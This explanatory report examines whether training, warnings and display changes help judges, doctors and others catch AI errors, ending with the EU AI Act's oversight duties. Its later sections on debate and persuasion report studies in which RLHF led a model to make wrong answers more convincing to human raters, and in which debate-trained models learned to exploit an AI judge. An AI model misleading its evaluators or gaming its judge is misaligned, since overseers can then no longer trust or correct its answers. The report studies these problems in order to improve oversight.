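The JudgeGPT trial can't show whether judges became more discerning, because it did not track which of the tool's answers were right and which ones judges accepted. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) points out that the researchers do not report how often the tool hallucinated. The model that sorted the chats received only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies. The researchers counted references to statutes and precedents in the opinions but don't report whether those authorities existed or supported the argument.

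We therefore don't know whether the hours spent practising source-checking had any effect. Judges may have kept opening every footnote or stopped after the last assignment. Even a judge who opens them all can miss some errors. She can use a footnote to check that a case exists and matches JudgeGPT's description, but not to discover that the keyword search missed a more relevant case, because that error, like the missed alarms in the Berlin simulator, leaves her nothing to check.

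Ash told a reporter that the way to fix hallucinations is to connect language models to a tool that can search for and verify sources, not just to make the models more intelligent. He may be right, but that would improve the AI and help judges whether or not they had been trained.

The researchers could still study errors by taking a random sample of the opinions they have from each group and looking up every citation. If judges on the targeted course cited fewer invented or irrelevant cases than judges with the same tool and the general course, that would be the first real evidence that the practice worked. To learn whether it also made judges reject good answers, the researchers would need a separate test in which each judge reviewed some correct drafts and some with planted errors.

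### A warning about invented citations

The trial could also have tested a warning, which is much cheaper than a course. Under the October 2024 design, judges with the tool and the general course would see a warning about hallucinations in JudgeGPT. The 2026 paper does not mention this warning, so it is unclear whether the judges ever saw it.

If these judges did see the warning, its effect can't be separated from the effects of the course and the tool. They differed from the judges on the targeted course in both the warning and the course, and from the judges without JudgeGPT in both the warning and the tool. The warning might explain part of the difference in use, because a judge told at every login that the tool invents cases may stop logging in. Showing the warning to a random half of the 180 judges would have been the simplest way to measure its effect.

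### The warning from State v. Loomis

Wisconsin has required a warning about AI advice since 2016. The requirement came from the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. An expert for the defence testified that COMPAS was not designed for deciding whether to imprison someone. The judge said that he had used the score only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

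The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge but set two conditions, as EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) explains. A score may not be the only factor that determines a sentence, and judges must receive a written warning about the tool's shortcomings. The warning goes in the presentence report, which, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, typically gives the court background on the offender. It has to make five points:

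- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores rely on data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
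- The tool's developers intended it for decisions by the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

These are reasonable concerns about COMPAS in general, but they give a judge little help in evaluating a particular score. Four of the five apply equally to every defendant. The other, about minority offenders, suggests where errors might be more common, but not which scores are wrong or by how much. The law professor Danielle Citron objected at the time that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If she is right, a warning that only makes judges suspicious may change little.

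Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the effect of a warning in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. According to Max Planck Law's summary, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, 878 Americans with jury experience assessed fifty real past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warning affected people's estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they were. It did not affect whether they would grant bail or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

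People changed their estimates but not their decisions, which can happen even when they take a warning seriously. Suppose someone refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk is higher than 50%. If a warning lowers her estimate for one defendant from 70% to 60%, she will still refuse him bail.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tried a plain-language version of the warning, and another that added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. The results were essentially the same, so legal jargon doesn't seem to have been the problem. A more likely reason is that, unlike Chiang and Yin's more successful warning, no version specified which predictions to doubt.

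The result may not carry over to judges in Wisconsin. The participants were lay people making bail decisions, but the court wrote its warning for sentencing. A sentencing judge chooses from a range of penalties, so a slightly lower estimate of risk could shorten a sentence by a few months even if it would not change a yes-or-no decision on bail. But a judge who sees the warning's five points in every presentence report may soon stop reading them.

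## Does changing how advice is shown work better than training?

The warning about COMPAS risk scores in Wisconsin's presentence reports is always the same, so it doesn't help a judge tell which scores to doubt. Software can instead show a warning beside a particular recommendation, or hide the advice until the user has reached their own answer. Changes like these affect how people make a decision without training them first. Some have made people more accurate in experiments, but often didn't help them catch more of the AI's errors.

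### A traffic light beside each recommendation

The Lahore researchers who found that AI-trained doctors did worse with flawed ChatGPT advice later tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either plain or with two added cues. The doctors worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

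One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models. Under the registered plan, the light would be red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 80% and 65%, the average is 80% and the light is red.

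Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, the cues raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. But an overall score can't show whether doctors rejected more of the flawed advice, made better use of the sound advice, or both.

Nor does the gain have to come from better judgement, because the light gives doctors new information about each case. Take the earlier example of the caseworker whose AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and who also gets 80 right by accepting 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Now add a light that is red for 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 4 of the 80 right ones. If she rejects everything marked red and treats the rest as before, she gets 86 cases right, as many as after the course in discernment.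 Her measured d′ more than doubles, from 1.03 to 2.23, but she is no better at judging a recommendation herself. If her office removed the light, she would go back to 80. (While the light is there, she would do better still by simply obeying it, which would give her 92.)

The light's accuracy depends on the models that rate the advice. The registered plan listed these as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also written the advice. That may matter little when researchers have planted the errors, since GPT-5.1 could well detect a flaw that someone else put into its answer. But it seems more likely to rate an answer highly when the mistake is its own, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The light could therefore work less well in a clinic than it did in the trial.

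The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The light probably mattered more, because the accuracy figure, like the Loomis warning, doesn't help people judge the advice in a particular case.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler change is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated court decisions in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see the tool's assessment before they confirm or modify it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. American judges override such tools far more often. The low rate in Catalonia doesn't prove over-reliance, since most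 of the agreement may concern prisoners whom the tool correctly rates as low-risk.

In the first experiment, 150 lay people in Spain each read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case it contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants first rated the probability of guilt themselves as high, medium or low, and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The other half did these steps in reverse order. A second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them.

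| When the AI was wrong | Decided first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: own verdict correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| First experiment: correct when confirming or modifying the AI's verdict | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Second experiment: correct in all three cases when confirming or modifying | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The large gap in the top row is between people who had not yet seen the wrong advice and people who had. It shows how much harm wrong advice can do, but not whether deciding first protects the final decision. The other two rows test that, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the first experiment, accuracy among people who had decided alone fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the wrong advice. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from deciding first, because the 9-point gap between the groups is compatible with anything from a loss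 of about 7 points to a gain of about 25.

Few people switched to the AI's verdict outright. When people confirmed or modified their answers, 10 of the 74 who had decided first agreed with it, as did 15 of the other 76. By subtraction, 32 people in the first group and 35 in the second must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice seems mainly to have made people unsure about cases that the witness statements should have settled. Recording an answer first doesn't prevent that doubt, which is reasonable when an unfamiliar system contradicts the evidence.

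Other experiments conflict on whether people should see the advice before or after making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which lay people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. The participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped doctors considerably before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. Doctors who had settled on a diagnosis may have ignored the suggestions, and the physicians in the dermatology study likewise deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. If the AI is usually right, showing its advice late could cause more wrong decisions than it prevents.

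Having people decide before they see the AI's advice also leaves a record of their own judgment, which is useful even if they then follow the AI. A court could send every case in which the judge's initial decision differed from the tool's advice to a second judge. Agudo and colleagues propose something similar, in which the AI gives a second opinion and an outside auditor or committee examines the disagreements.

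### Making people stop and think

Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements so that people think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

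Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing methods on 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

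| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing methods reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing method. When the AI was wrong, the forcing methods raised accuracy by 19 points, so people were not just rejecting all advice more often. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller loss offset most of the gain. Even with the forcing methods, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI.

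A stricter measure required people to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. On that measure, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The methods also made the system seem more complex. Participants rated its complexity at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64, though they didn't find the task more difficult. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an employer who chose software based on staff preference might choose the version that let more errors through. A 30-second wait on each of 40 files would also add 20 minutes to a caseworker's day.

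Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people improved significantly on the full task, from 2% correct to 11%, while the others' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove, so the benefits were more evenly shared than the conclusion suggests. The people who enjoy effortful thinking also liked the forcing methods less than the others did.

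*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment that was closer to courtroom work than the meal-planning task. In it, 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Pausing can help people who know enough to reach the right answer but haven't used that knowledge, but it is less likely to help when the case file contains few clues to what the patient will do.

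### Explanations and split-up advice

Software can also show more of how the AI reached its answer, which helps when the explanation makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The footnotes in JudgeGPT are useful because a judge can open a cited case much faster than she could search for it. A list of the facts behind a risk score is less useful, because she still can't check the prediction.

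An explanation that people can't easily check may only make the advice more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. It also describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

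The paper's own experiment tested whether splitting advice into parts would help. The 240 participants had experience buying used cars, but none were professional dealers. They judged whether an asking price was reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

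| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Split-up advice | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| Split-up advice, explained | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

The paper counts every correct decision as appropriate reliance, which by that measure rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But participants caught fewer of the AI's errors with the fullest display (35.4%) than with the plainest (43.8%). Their discernment hardly changed, and they made more correct decisions because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. Accepting all of it would have made them right 75% of the time. The rise also combines the effects of two changes to the display. Splitting up the advice had no statistically significant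 effect on overall accuracy, and adding explanations had a small one.

When the photographs and the specifications led the AI to the same verdict, showing participants this agreement raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also cut the share of errors they caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two led to different verdicts, showing the conflict made no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement did not make its advice more likely to be right.

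The traffic light in the Lahore trial carries the same risk, because a green light also depends on agreement between three models. Their agreement is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes, and a doctor can't tell from the colour whether they do.

### With and without the display

None of these experiments gave some people a course and others a new display, so they can't show which works better. Every doctor in the Lahore trial had completed at least 10 hours of training on language models before it began. The trial shows that the cues helped trained doctors, but untrained doctors might have gained more from them or might have ignored them. The trial's 7.6-point gain also can't be compared fairly with the gain from a course in a different experiment.

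Researchers could find out whether the light works better than training by dividing doctors into four groups that get the training, the light, both or neither. All the doctors would then judge advice on a final set of cases without the light. If the training had improved their ability to tell good advice from bad, it should still help on these cases. The light would help only if doctors had learned from it which kinds of advice to doubt.

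The way software helps can affect decisions made after the help stops. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players use software that, at critical moments, either showed the best move or only flagged the moment as important. Seeing the best move helped more at that moment, but players made more mistakes afterwards. The flags improved play both at that moment and in later moves. For expert players, the flag alone gave over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players often needed more help. The experiment followed players only within a game, so it doesn't show that the flags taught them anything lasting.

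A display can supply facts that no course could teach in advance, such as the outputs of three other models for a particular patient. It also works for people who have forgotten their training, as long as they look at it. A course can prepare people for cases where the display shows no warning, and can teach them what a green light does and doesn't mean. In a court, for example, software could mark every citation in a draft ruling that doesn't match a real case, and a judge would need little training to use the marks. But if a cited case is real and doesn't support the argument, the software may not mark it, and the judge will find the error only by reading the case and knowing the law.

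## Can people check advice from an AI that is better than they are?

In a yes-or-no task, someone who reviews an AI's advice improves on it only if more than half of their changes are correct. This gets harder as the AI gets better, because the AI makes fewer errors and a larger share of the advice the reviewer rejects is right. People can still catch errors by an AI that is better than they are if they can check an answer without working it out themselves, for example by looking up a case that a draft ruling cites. Without such a check, people who make the final decision tend to do better than they would alone but worse than the AI.

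### When overriding lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A reviewer rejects a share e of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer produces a right decision and rejecting a right one produces a wrong decision, so

$$\text{accuracy with the reviewer} = a(1-r) + (1-a)e$$

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

$$\frac{e}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

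If the AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one for most of their rejections to be correct. That threshold rises to 19 times if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to 99 times if it is right 99% of the time.

The caseworker in the earlier example rejects 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, so she is exactly four times as likely to reject advice when it is wrong. The table shows what happens if she keeps those rates while her employer buys increasingly accurate systems.

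| AI right in 100 cases | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| 95 | 2 | 9.5 | 87.5 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 89.5 |

Once the AI is more than 80% accurate, she would do better to accept all its advice, though she may well feel that they make a good team because her results improve with every purchase. After the course in discernment, when she rejected 70% of wrong advice, that limit would rise only to 87.5%. Even after the course, she could improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time only if she rejected less than 4% of right advice, down from 10%.

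The table's totals for a better AI may even be too high, because they are calculated as if she always catches the same share of errors. As an AI improves, its obvious mistakes may disappear first. If the AI went from 80 to 95 right answers and the 8 errors she used to catch were among the 15 that disappeared, she would catch none of the remaining 5, and her total would be 85.5.

If a person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the earlier formula shows that the AI is right in 93% of their disagreements. The person therefore needs a particular reason to override it.

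With the 95% accurate AI, the caseworker wrongly overrules 9.5 right answers for every 2 wrong ones she corrects. Her overrides therefore help only if wrongly following the AI is more than 4.75 times as bad as wrongly overruling it.

### What experiments on people and AI together have found

The caseworker's pattern is common in real experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates this work, covers far more experiments. Both report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

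| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss in the second row may not have grown, because the margins of error overlap. The update contains 1,955 comparisons with people alone, but only 171 of them include a test of the AI alone. Most studies in this field therefore can't show whether the person added anything to the AI.

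In the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People sorting hotel reviews into genuine and fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In every hundred pictures, the AI made 27 errors, and the bird group must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90%. The hotel group scored lower than the AI alone, so they must have rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones.

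Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That fits these two tasks, since the AI's accuracy was the same in both. But the pooled results can be explained without it. The caseworker's discernment is the same in every row of her table, and she still goes from improving on the AI's results to making them worse.

In the meta-analysis, whether participants were professionals made no significant difference to the result, and neither did explanations or showing the AI's confidence. However, the experiments varied greatly, and most gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most left out features such as outcome feedback. Studies with feedback had somewhat better results,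 though the evidence is tentative. Explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the differences.

Results in medicine look similar. In a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

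Some writers conclude that doctors should leave a task to an AI once it is consistently better at it than they are. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that having doctors correct such an AI will probably make care worse. The arithmetic supports this argument if doctors override the AI as freely as the caseworker does. But Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated cases, and an average over past experiments can't show what doctors would do after practising with a particular system's errors. Two of the four also have a financial interest, since one runs an AI health company and the other invests in that company and in OpenAI.

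### A banker's final say

A field experiment at a large German savings bank found no clear loss from giving people the final say. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right on 73% of new loans. They asked 27 experienced bankers to assess ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24. For each loan, they rated the risk and recommended for or against investing, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers earned ten euros for each correct recommendation in a small random sample.

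The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. Their accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The experiment included too few bankers and loans to show that the two were equally accurate.

These figures imply that the bankers were right about 45% of the time when they departed from the AI's advice, slightly worse than chance. They changed nearly a third of the advice, with no detectable benefit or harm. Some of the changes weren't deliberate overrides, because the bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation.

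The bankers' involvement mattered more to the customers. Yang and colleagues gave customers money to invest in ten of the loans and randomly varied the advice they received. Some got the AI's advice. Others got the advice that bankers most often gave after seeing the AI's rating, labelled as coming from either a banker working with an AI or just a banker. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially for risky loans, and ended up better off. They followed it about equally under either label, which suggests they didn't expect a banker and an AI together to be especially accurate. A separate online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement mattered because of emotional trust.

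The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans, so customers probably gained because they followed decent advice more often, not because the bankers had improved it. The same trust would have lost them money if the advice had been bad. A human reviewer can therefore make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. A patient or defendant might likewise be reassured by a professional's approval of an AI's recommendation, even if the professional had not improved it.

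### Checking an answer without producing it

The override calculation depends on how often the reviewer rejects wrong answers and how often she rejects right ones, not on how well she could do the task alone. For some tasks, she can judge answers that she could never have produced.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they can check 89 × 97 with one multiplication. Similarly, a clerk who couldn't write a legal brief can still look up every case it cites and find the ones that don't exist. If she rejects only citations that she can't find in a complete database, she will wrongly reject almost no good ones, so she can improve on an AI whose citations are right 99% of the time.

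A judge has no easier way to check a risk score than to predict for herself whether the defendant will miss court. That is as hard as the tool's task, and she may do it less well.

Much professional work falls between these cases. If an AI summarises a 400-page court record, a judge can compare each sentence with the page it cites, but to find an important omission she would have to read the record itself. Even a check that is possible in principle doesn't help if she has only ten minutes for the file.

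AI can help people check advice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which criticisms written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But the models sometimes invented problems, and a reviewer who believes one of these may reject a correct answer.

### Hearing from two advisers instead of one

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to make hard answers easier to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. If one system makes a false claim, the other can expose it, so the person only has to settle the points they disagree on. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

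*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human debaters, mostly from a university debating team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, and an evaluator who hadn't read it chose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could reveal short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other evaluators questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

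Evaluators were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser. In a typical debate, they saw only about 3.5% of the story. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, evaluators did no better after a debate than after questioning one adviser, partly because GPT-4 was bad at choosing quotations and at arguing for wrong answers.

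A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human evaluators were right 88% of the time with a debate and 78% with a single AI adviser, compared with 60% with only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues note that this result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, the debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story.

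In both experiments, the debaters knew more than the evaluators only because they had read the story. The evaluators were more like a judge who hasn't read the whole file than a patient whose doctor has both more information and more skill.

More recent experiments have used questions that people can't settle by quoting a short story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about a little-known technology. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among people who talked to a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

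Debate moved people in the right direction, but they were right only 57.6% of the time, and guessing would have produced 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people read these debates, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Majority votes among several people who had read the same debate did better and were right 62.5% of the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

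Debate may also be less useful in practice than the comparison with a single adviser suggests. The experimenters told that adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good AI that gives its own opinion is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assisted evaluators did no better overall than people who simply consulted a strong model. The researchers knew of no published method that had beaten simply consulting the model when tested with human evaluators and a modern AI. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because their single adviser also argued for an assigned side.

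### Whether the evaluators learned to judge

Debate changes the information people see, but these experiments provide little evidence on whether training makes people better at judging that information. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 evaluators, trained them and kept 21, based on how far they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers. The 21 then had five weeks of practice before the final test, during which they got no feedback. Selection, training and practice may all have contributed to the 88%, and no untrained group judged the same debates.

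Michael and colleagues gave feedback after each debate, but their main results don't separate early debates from late ones. Their analysis of mistakes suggests what a course might teach. Evaluators missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong. In 33%, they stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters couldn't respond to their latest reasoning. Evaluators were also overconfident when they felt most certain.

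Michael and colleagues think that more training could reduce these errors. That seems reasonable for the error of stopping too early, although a rule requiring one more round would fix it without training. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged only one debate, so they could not improve with practice.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Practice also helps less if the AI's errors become harder to recognise. Developers commonly have people rate a language model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. If the raters can't always tell which answers are right, this training also rewards wrong answers that look right.

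*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to evaluate a model's answers. Participants had between 3 and 10 minutes for each answer. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people found its answers more convincing. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems, although nobody had instructed the model to mislead them. A professional who had practised on the earlier version's mistakes might therefore have been less prepared to spot the later version's.

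These were 2024 models, and developers have since tried other methods, including training models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which such training made a model better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI judging them.

Current models are very persuasive when someone tells them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with an AI or a human. The AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising charity donations.

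About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters' persuasiveness. The study trained the persuaders rather than their audience, so it doesn't show whether training can help people resist a persuasive AI. Policy opinions also have no correct answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The listeners had trouble recognising false statements. The number of inaccurate claims a speaker made was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Most of the persuasive effect faded within five to ten months, which would be too late for a judge who has to rule the same day.

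The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking 37 takes over an hour and checking 12 takes 24 minutes. A court could limit how many claims an AI makes in support of a recommendation so that a judge has time to check them, but the study didn't test whether people who saw fewer claims were better at spotting the false ones.

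## How much evidence stands behind rules that require trained overseers?

From December 2027, EU law will require courts that use high-risk AI systems to assign trained people to oversee them. It doesn't specify how to check that the training works. Two of the randomised trials described so far varied the training that professionals received, and neither showed that the training made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

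### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop or sell AI systems, from deployers, which use them at work. A court that buys a tool is a deployer.

| | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
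| Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | A system that people can properly oversee | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence and training | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The regulation explains that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and that it burdened smaller companies in particular.

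The EU's new wording took effect on 27 July 2026. National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 a week later, on 3 August, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, so they never had the chance to enforce the stricter version.

The amendment delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, which include the administration of justice. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

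The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits and "remain aware" of automation bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a vendor can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the court decides how long a judge has for each file.

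The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. This is stricter than the new Article 4 because it requires overseers to be competent. However, Article 26 doesn't define competence or provide a way to measure it.

### A duty to train, with no duty to show results

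Suppose a court sends 30 judges on a half-day course about its new risk assessment tool. Afterwards, the court could show that all 30 attended, that they can explain automation bias, or that they now accept wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. Only the last would show that they had become better overseers. The debiasing experiments in Pittsburgh showed that people who can name a bias don't necessarily avoid it.

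Article 4 doesn't require that kind of evidence. The European Commission said in guidance on the original version that organisations didn't have to measure what their employees know about AI, and the amended version requires less. The Commission doesn't require a certificate either. On Article 26, a compliance commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

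*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) concludes that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 calls for. The paper is a policy brief and doesn't describe a systematic search, and the French school workshop did produce some signs of better judgement, although in teenagers. But its explanation for the lack of evidence is convincing. Companies mostly train people to use AI productively, which is a different skill from noticing when it fails. Training providers can sell courses that look compliant without testing whether anyone learned anything. And the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public.

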